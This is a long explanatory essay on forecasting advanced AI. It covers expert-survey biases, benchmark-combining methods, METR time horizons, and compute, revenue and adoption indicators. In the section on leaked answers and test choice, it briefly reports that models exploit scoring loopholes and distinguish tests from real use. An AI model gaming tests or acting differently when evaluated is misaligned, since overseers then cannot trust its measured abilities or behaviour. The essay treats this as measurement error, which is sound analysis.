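The leaders of AI companies give some of the earliest dates. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, quotes Elon Musk on digital superintelligence: "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure." In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The typical LEAP expert expects considerably slower progress.

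A company that says its product will soon transform the economy can raise more money and hire more easily, so its leaders have a reason to favour early dates. But they also see unreleased models and know their own spending plans, so they may predict early dates because they are better informed. LEAP helps somewhat to distinguish these explanations. Its industry members forecast about the same as its academics, which suggests that working in the industry isn't enough to produce very early dates. This is weak evidence about company insiders, though, because only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies.

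Concern for reputation can bias forecasts toward earlier or later dates. A researcher may avoid giving an early date for fear of sounding naive, or a very late one for fear of sounding obstructive. Alexander suggests that many experts choose a number for what it signals. For instance, an expert might say six years to convey that a problem is hard but that good people are working on it.

Anonymity weakens these motives, and AI Impacts promised it. Paying for accuracy would weaken them further, because forecasters would lose money by giving a fashionable but wrong answer. Payment works well for questions about next year but less well for distant forecasts, because a researcher who predicts 2047 won't care much about a bonus due then.

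### Is AGI always 20 years away?

Critics have long accused AI experts of always predicting that human-level AI will arrive soon enough to attract funding but late enough that nobody will hold them to the prediction. Another version of this charge, the Maes-Garreau law, is that experts predict it will arrive just within their own lifetimes, so that it can save them from death.

Armstrong and Sotala tested both. They started from 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint for ranges. They then calculated how far away that year was when the person made the prediction.

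The data don't support the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If predictions were spread evenly over 50 years, about a fifth would fall in that ten-year window by chance. AI Impacts later tested whether older people predicted shorter waits, as they should if people expected AI at the end of their lives. In the cleaned-up data, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

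The evidence fits the convenient-distance version somewhat better. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). This is a noticeable cluster, but two-thirds of the expert predictions gave some other distance. Armstrong and Sotala took the resemblance between the groups as a sign that experts add little. However, AI Impacts warned in 2015 that the analysis behind that comparison contained errors, and the groups may resemble each other because non-experts get their dates from experts.

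Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 failed predictions looked much like the rest. This counts less against the forecasters than it seems to, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had already passed, so failed predictions would tend to be short-range whatever the forecasters' motives.

AI Impacts rechecked the data, removing duplicates, survey results and some predictions that were not about general AI, and adding a few that were missing. This left 65 predictions. Those made before 2000 and those made from 2000 onwards placed AI a similar number of years ahead, with a gap between the two distributions of at most about 15 percentage points. The exception was six predictions from before 1980. All six were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Those six may reflect who made public predictions more than what the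 field expected. In the 1970s Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists, and most of them apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

Forecasts that always put AI the same number of years away are not necessarily mistaken. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever has happened so far, should always give it an even chance of arriving within the next 20 years. This view would be reasonable if AI depended on a lucky discovery, but it is harder to defend for someone who thinks the field is making steady progress towards a known goal.

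Surveys allow a better test, because they put the same questions to similar people at different times. Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 answers on 32 milestones and found that the median predicted date had moved three years later over those six years. That is halfway between keeping the same date and always predicting the same number of years ahead. The questionnaire may encourage this shift. Half the respondents give probabilities for the same fixed intervals in every round, so anyone who repeats an old probability moves the predicted date later by the time that has passed.

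Experts put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 45 years away in the 2016 survey, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, so their forecasts don't fit the claim that they always place AI the same number of years away. At most, the evidence supports a mild tendency to choose round, comfortable distances, which experts abandon after an event as conspicuous as the release of ChatGPT.

### Ranges that are too narrow

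In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who works on the security of AI systems, invited readers of his website to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For quantities such as the value of the leading AI companies, he asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. About nine in ten of a well-calibrated person's ranges should contain the answer.

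Carlini (2025) published readers' forecasts before he could score them, but some were already certain to be wrong. For one question, readers forecast the share of human contestants that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Their ranges were so narrow and so scattered that at least half must miss, whatever the result, even though anyone unsure could have answered "0 to 100%". On another question, some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Carlini liked one reader's much wider range, from $2 billion to $20 trillion.

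One bad question doesn't prove much, since a group could make up for it by doing better than 90% on the others. But Carlini saw the same pattern throughout, both among people who expect AGI soon and among people who think AI is mostly hype. His respondents were not a sample of experts, but experts may have the same problem. Alexander found that most of the milestones AI had reached by early 2023 came before the start of their 90% ranges in the 2022 survey.

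Forecasters can be overconfident about an early date or a late one. Averaging forecasts reduces overconfidence when confident forecasters disagree, but not when everyone is overconfident about the same thing. Practice with scored questions reduces it more directly.

### Old information

Surveys are published after a delay, and respondents may already be out of date when they answer. The 2022 survey repeated every milestone from 2016, including some that AI had since reached. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat top professionals at poker, and three judges Alexander consulted agreed that this met the survey's poker milestone. The 2022 respondents expected AI to reach that milestone in 2027. They also expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python in 2025, a milestone the judges dated to 2021.

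Perhaps respondents assumed that a survey about the future would not ask about the past, and concluded that they had misunderstood the question. That explanation does not apply to one case in Carlini's quiz, where some readers were 90% sure that the best AI system in 2027 would still lose to most contestants in programming contests, even though a model already available had probably passed that level. Carlini suspects that these readers had last tried an AI system in early 2023.

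When AI is advancing quickly, forecasters with outdated information predict that advances will come later than they do. Specialists can make this mistake too, because someone who works on robot arms may not follow language models. A short briefing on what current systems can do would help, although whoever writes it will influence the answers. Frequent surveys also help, since forecasts from a monthly panel such as LEAP can take a new model into account long before those from a survey that takes 21 months to publish.

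### A vote share reported as a probability

Experts can also answer a question correctly but have their answer misreported. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow scenario a 28% chance.

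Forecasters were predicting what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. Using a vote makes the forecasts easy to score, since no official statistic could settle whether the world matches a scenario that covers both novels and cancer. But a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win.

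Readers can't work out how likely a panellist thinks a scenario is from the share of the panel she expects to choose it. Suppose one panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't, so her forecast of the share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%. Another panellist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 18% of the panel to choose rapid progress anyway, so he gives the same forecast.

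The error likely inflates the estimates for unlikely scenarios, because a few panellists will probably choose them whatever happens. Even a true probability would need qualifying, because the closest of three scenarios can still be inaccurate.

Readers pointed out the problem in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The original wording could have led anyone building a pool to enter 23% as a probability, though the survey had never asked the panel for one. The survey could remove this fault completely by asking for the probability that each scenario will get the most votes.

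### Do indicators avoid these problems?

A pool that includes expert opinion inherits all of these biases, but they have less effect when the experts get less weight. The other indicators avoid some of them. A test score doesn't depend on who responded to a survey, and it can be only days old. Measurements are also less exposed to experts' career interests, but many are published by companies that have their own interests to protect and can choose which results to release.

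Choosing which indicators to use brings back other biases. Armstrong and Sotala point out that forecasts based on factors such as computer speed still need an expert to judge why that factor matters and others don't. That expert may well be an optimist who entered the field because it looked promising. Someone must also decide what level of the indicator counts as AGI, which raises the same problem as HLMI and FAOL. Here one analyst answers the question, so there is no second group whose answers could reveal the effect of the wording.

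Forecasts from explicit models can differ even more than survey answers do. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Wynroe and colleagues that compared several. A model that compares computing power with biological brains gave a median date of 2052, and one based on simulating a whole human brain gave 2064. Two others gave dates after 2100, and one that counts the insights still needed gave a date after 3000. Some of the gap comes from different definitions of the event, but much of it must come from the choice of what to measure. Judgement-based forecasts in the same review, including those from a forecasting platform and a group of skilled forecasters, had medians between 2039 and 2060.

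Forecasts based on fitted trends can also be overconfident. An analyst who draws a narrow band around a trend usually allows for scatter in the data, but not for the chance that the trend will bend or that a straight line was the wrong shape.

Even so, writing the judgement down as a rule can improve forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that when experts forecast badly, a simple model built from their own stated criteria often does better. A model applies the same weights every time, so its forecast doesn't change just because a question mentions surgeons. This is a reason to expect some benefit from a pool even when experts choose everything in it. However, the method works best where outcomes are frequent enough to reveal a bad model, and there are no past arrivals of AGI to check a model against.

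## Combining many test scores into one measure of capability

Of all the indicators, test scores come closest to measuring what AI systems can do. Unfortunately, no single test stays useful for long.

A test, or benchmark, is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many AI models. It can distinguish between models only while they get some items right and others wrong. When the leading models get nearly everything right, the test is saturated, and a better model has little room to score higher. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often saturate within two years of release. A test can also be too hard to be useful. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both have scored 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, even though the second was much more capable.

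A chart of one test covers a few years of progress at most, so a longer record requires combining several tests. Averaging the scores doesn't work, because most models have scores on only some of the tests, and adding a hard test lowers the average.

### Putting models and tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how capable the models are and how hard the tests are at the same time. Some of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, and the others at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study. They give each model a capability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score is

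score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score rises as capability increases. It is shallow if the test mixes easy and hard questions, and steep if all the questions are about equally hard, since a model that can answer one can probably answer most of the others.

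The formula closely resembles one from item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate people's ability from their answers to exam questions. Ho and colleagues apply the formula to whole-test scores because many AI tests have no published question-by-question results.

We can place tests on the same scale if some of the same models have taken them. Suppose models X and Y both take an easy test with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. X scores 73% and Y scores 88%, so their capabilities are 1 and 2. They also take a harder test, on which X scores 12% and Y scores 50%. A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, so the harder test has a difficulty of 2. X's capability is one unit below that, so its score of 12% implies a slope of 2. A newer model, Z, takes only the harder test and scores 88%, which gives it a capability of 3. We can now compare Z with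 X even though Z hasn't taken the easy test, on which the formula predicts it would score 95%.

Two shared models are enough here because the invented scores fit the formula exactly. Real scores don't, so Ho and colleagues used 1,324 of them, from 179 models and 38 tests, which covers only about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer tests, because such models do little to connect the tests. They then fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

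The scores alone can't determine where zero falls on the scale or how large a unit is. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fix both the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The calculation uses no release dates or data on computing power, so the steady rise is not built into the method.

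A capability index gives each model a single score estimated in this way. Epoch AI maintains one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method but rescales the scores to larger numbers. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since moved to the top of the index.

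### Why straight lines through raw scores mislead

Under this formula, the same gain in capability can raise scores by different amounts on different tests, which people often mistake for a difference in the speed of progress. If a test has a slope of 2 and the best model's capability is 0.5 units above the test's difficulty, the model scores σ(1), or 73%. After a typical year's gain of 0.55 units, the best model scores σ(2.1), or 89%. On a harder test with the same slope, where the best model starts 1.5 units below the difficulty, the same gain raises the score from 5% to 13%. The same year's progress therefore adds 16 percentage points on the first test and 8 on the second.

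Someone who has seen only that first year of scores on the harder test might project a steady gain of about 8 points a year.

| Years from now | Straight line | Score if capability rises steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 21% | 31% |
| 3 | 30% | 57% |
| 4 | 38% | 80% |
| 5 | 46% | 92% |

The straight line reaches 50% after about five and a half years, and the curve reaches it after less than three. The straight-line forecast is this wrong even if capability grows at a steady rate. People mostly ask for forecasts about tests on which AI still does badly, so those who extrapolate in a straight line will usually underestimate progress.

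Readers make the opposite mistake further up the curve. The score rises by 23 points between the third and fourth years, so a reader who extended that line would predict 103% for the fifth. When the score levels off at 92%, the same reader may conclude that AI progress has stalled, although capability is still rising as fast as before.

Forecasting from very low scores is difficult even with the right curve. With a slope of 2, the difference between scoring 3% and 7% is about 0.44 units, or almost ten months of progress, but on a short test a few lucky answers may account for it. Ho and colleagues also think they probably overestimate how hard the newest tests are, because few models have done well on them yet. A forecaster who relied on those estimates would predict high scores too late, as the straight line does, though presumably by less.

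The logistic curve also ignores some features of real tests. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions scores 25%, not 0%, and if some of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect model will score below 100%.

### METR's time horizon

No one can tell from an index score of 166 what a model can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure in more familiar units, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. The researchers developed the measure at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

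According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI model. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives an unusually slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate instead.

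The AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the curve is

probability of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

This is almost the Rosetta Stone formula, with log *h* as the capability and log *t* as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas Ho and colleagues infer it from the models' scores.

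Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 0.6 when the logarithms are base 2. The model would have a 77% chance of completing a task that takes a person half an hour, a 50% chance on a two-hour task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes. The gap between the two horizons can also be large in practice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The longest 50% horizon that METR had published by the end of January was about five hours.

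A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could split the work.

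METR measures how long each task takes people who don't know the project, which makes them more like new hires than experienced staff. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner, so METR thinks its times are probably too long. If they are, the horizons overstate the length of familiar work that a model can take over.

### The latest values

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The table shows five of these estimates, along with METR's later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

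| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method that had made recent models look better than they were. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file now lists 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5.

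The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model succeeded on most of the tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally and that the tasks are nearly saturated. METR had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those. When few tasks are too hard for a model, the data don't show where its success rate falls to 50%, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR (2026) warned in a March note that saturation was making its results more sensitive to such assumptions. Correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less.

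In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It then built longer tasks. The resulting update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) covers abilities that matter for AI research, which it describes as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

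The time horizon has the same weakness as any other test. It has stayed useful longer than most because its scale has no upper limit and METR can add harder tasks. But timing a task that takes a person a month requires a month of skilled work, and ideally several people should attempt it. METR will probably have to rely more on estimated times as models improve.

### Are the steps equal?

Statements such as "progress has doubled in speed" make sense only if each step on the capability scale represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has this property, unlike a thermometer's scale.

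Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a clear example of unequal steps in METR's data. He recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Beyond 30 minutes, the assumption holds fairly well. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so METR's chart may exaggerate how much they improved in those two years.

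The steps on the Rosetta Stone scale are equal only if the logistic curve is the right shape. With a different curve, the ranking of models would probably stay much the same, but some gaps between them would widen and others would shrink.

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the speed of progress. In their best fit, the leading models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. This 1.95-fold increase was just below the threshold of 2 they had set for declaring an acceleration. On simulated data, their method usually detected a real doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations where the speed was constant. The 2024 result is weak evidence by itself. It is more believable because METR's time horizons also seem to have started growing faster that year, although the two measures cover many of the same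 models and skills.

### Leaked answers, training for the test and the choice of tests

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data, so the model can score well by recall. Sarma and colleagues say that researchers have documented contamination across widely used tests. On a test with a slope of 2, leaked answers that raised a score from 50% to 73% would look like 0.5 units of extra capability, or about 11 months of progress. Combining many tests dilutes this error if only one or two have leaked, but helps much less if most of the older, public tests have. A better remedy is to keep the questions secret, as METR does with some of its tasks, or to replace them regularly.

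Developers can also train a model on material that resembles a test without using its actual questions. It's hard to say when this counts as cheating, because training on programming problems may make a model better at programming in general. The score is misleading only to the extent that the improvement doesn't carry over to other work. Ho and colleagues reduce the problem by leaving out systems built specifically for one test.

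Models sometimes find loopholes too, such as a flaw in the scoring program that lets them get credit without doing the task. METR searches its results for signs of this, and several people review the suspicious cases. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often exploit loopholes in tests and distinguish tests from real use. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, even a secret test with perfect scoring can mislead.

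The choice of tests affects the result even when all the scores are genuine. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their 38 tests probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one test into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index without adding information. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Together these changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the difference mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance. Both figures describe fast exponential growth, but extrapolating them for several years gives very different forecasts.

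### Do all the tests measure the same thing?

A single index makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and the evidence suggests that they mostly do. The Rosetta Stone formula accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on tests with more than 40 scores, and 71% on tests with more than 25. These figures somewhat overstate how well the formula would predict new scores, because Ho and colleagues compared it with the same scores they used to fit it.

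METR's time horizons offered a fairer check because they had not been used to build the scale. The relationship between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon was fitted on about 60% of the models that had both measures, then tested on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation. The median for the 18 single tests with enough data was 62%, although a few beat the combined scale on small numbers of models.

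Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed essentially the same scores with principal components analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that account for most of the differences between models. According to Ho and colleagues, he found that two quantities were enough. The first was roughly general capability. He called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

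Some of this agreement would appear even if the skills had little to do with each other. Newer models generally have more computing power and better training behind them, so almost any two abilities will rise together over time, much as children's vocabulary and shoe size do. A stronger test would compare models released at the same time with similar resources. Current leading models can rank differently on different skills. On Epoch AI's separate indices, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 in mathematics but trails it in software engineering, where Lee gives them scores of 164 and 167.

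A strong common factor makes it easier to build an index, but it weakens the case for treating agreement among tests as independent confirmation. If one underlying quantity drives most of the scores, 38 rising tests may provide little more independent evidence than two or three. Pooling them as separate sources would produce far too much confidence in the result. It would be safer to include the index once and look elsewhere for independent evidence.

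The common factor also covers only skills that somebody has tested, and tests favour work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results in training. Models do worse when quality is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in METR's November update in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work and that none of the models, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of employees.

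*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index with figures from OpenAI and Google about AI's performance on their internal work. The inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because the companies' tasks are messier than METR's and the inferred horizons are not direct measurements. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a gap of this size is compatible with its account.

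The shortest of those horizons matters most for forecasting HLMI, because HLMI covers every task. An index based mainly on programming and mathematics could rise for years while weakness in some untested skill delayed HLMI.

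## Evidence from compute, money, use and research speed

Test scores mostly cover work that a computer can mark. Other indicators measure what goes into AI systems, such as computing power and money, or what happens when people use them, such as sales and profits. Forecasters need to know whether each indicator tends to change before AI's abilities do (a leading indicator) or after them (a lagging indicator).

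Leading indicators are more useful for predicting dates, but lagging ones can still help. Sales can add to what a forecaster knows about AI's abilities because test scores measure ability imperfectly. Poor sales of a model with excellent scores would be a reason to doubt the scores.

### Computing power and investment

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For leading models, it has grown about four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to estimates that Sarma and colleagues cite from Epoch AI and others. Developers often keep the figures for their newest models secret, but a rough outside guess for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is 10²⁷ operations, about what the long-run trend would predict.

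Compute is an early indicator of AI ability because a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it. Investment is an even earlier indicator because the developer first has to pay for chips and data centres. Sarma and colleagues put annual spending on AI infrastructure by companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at over $300 billion, a 2025 figure. By comparison, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade.

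Investment gives a fair idea of how much compute developers will have over the next year or two, but it is a poorer guide to when they expect AGI. A company that thinks AGI is probably far off may still invest heavily, because it would be disastrous if a competitor got there first. Sarma and colleagues add that these companies have few other investments as attractive.

A forecaster who watches only training compute will also miss gains from better methods. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power to answer a question.

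### Revenue

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* tracks the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. Revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. The last figure is shaky because it projects a few months of growth over a whole year. Growth of 68% in one quarter compounds to eightfold, but 50% compounds to only fivefold.

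The combined growth rate could also have risen without any company growing faster than before. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and that Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If two companies grew at a steady 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined growth rate would rise as the faster-growing company became a larger share of the total.

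| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | 123 | 100 | 223 | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 429 | 1,000 | 1,429 | 6.4-fold |

Neither company changes pace, but the total seems to accelerate.

Revenue mostly lags AI ability, since customers can't pay for a model that doesn't exist yet. It also precedes further progress, because it pays for more compute. Revenue probably understates how useful AI is. Todd expects fierce competition from freely available models to hold prices below what AI's work is worth.

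### Use by firms and workers

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

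These figures lag behind AI's abilities, sometimes by a long time. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories in which productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months.

Adoption also depends on many things other than what AI can do. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Differences between models can't explain much of that gap, since people in many of these places could use the same ones. If adoption can vary this much when AI's abilities are the same, a rise in adoption is weak evidence that those abilities have improved.

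### Workers' ratings of AI output

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, came closer to measuring ability on ordinary work. They took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what workers do and gave examples of them to 41 AI models. People with experience of the job then rated the results on a scale from 1 to 9, giving over 60,000 ratings in total. A rating of 7 means a manager would accept the work without edits as meeting the minimum requirements.

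| Standard met without edits | All 41 models | Leading models by 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60% | 88–97% |
| Average worker's quality | 50% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker | 27% | 78–91% |

On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, leading models' success rate at the lowest standard rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. These ratings rise with ability, as test scores do, but they cover work that computers cannot grade.

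Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. A tenfold increase in length lowered success from 60% to about 53%. On a METR-style curve with a β of 0.6, the value in the earlier example, the same increase would lower it from 50% to 12%. This difference affects how to interpret a doubling time. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, yet success rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Because a tenfold increase in length lowers success by less than seven points, a yearly gain of nine points is enough for four or five doublings.

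Mertens and colleagues excluded purely physical tasks and used GPT-4 to select those on which AI might save at least 10% of a worker's time, so the tasks were not a representative sample of all work. Even a 97% success rate on these tasks would fall short of HLMI.

### The speed of AI research

If AI helps researchers build better AI, progress can speed up before the better models appear. Sarma and colleagues consider this the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in ability. Most of the evidence is inside AI companies.

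METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

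Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. He adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If METR is right, a forecaster who tracked only compute would have missed the acceleration.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds it impossible to maintain, once unreleased internal models are included, that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks one could argue this from public models alone.

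METR calculated the published figure by comparing how fast scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. The figure is therefore based on test scores, and pooling it with the index partly counts the same evidence twice. METR also saw other kinds of evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how strongly this evidence supports the estimate. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

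#### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' output. She treats a model's ability as the product of training compute and better methods, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. If each used to supply half of the growth, and total growth doubles from 1 to 2 while compute still supplies 0.5, methods must supply 1.5, three times as much as before. If methods used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

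Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that progress on methods is proportional to the square root of labour when experimental compute stays fixed. Making progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times the labour. She raises this estimate to about ten times because easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up.

The labour needed for a given speed-up depends heavily on the assumption that progress varies with the square root of labour. If the exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, a 2.5-fold speed-up would need about 3.7 times the labour, not 6.25 times.

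Cotra notes that her figure is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. That agreement doesn't add much support for her figure. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge such effects. Researchers may also mainly notice how much faster they write code. Kwa points out that faster coding can raise output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. Someone who spends half their time on other work could at most double their output, even if coding took no time.

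#### Google DeepMind's different answer

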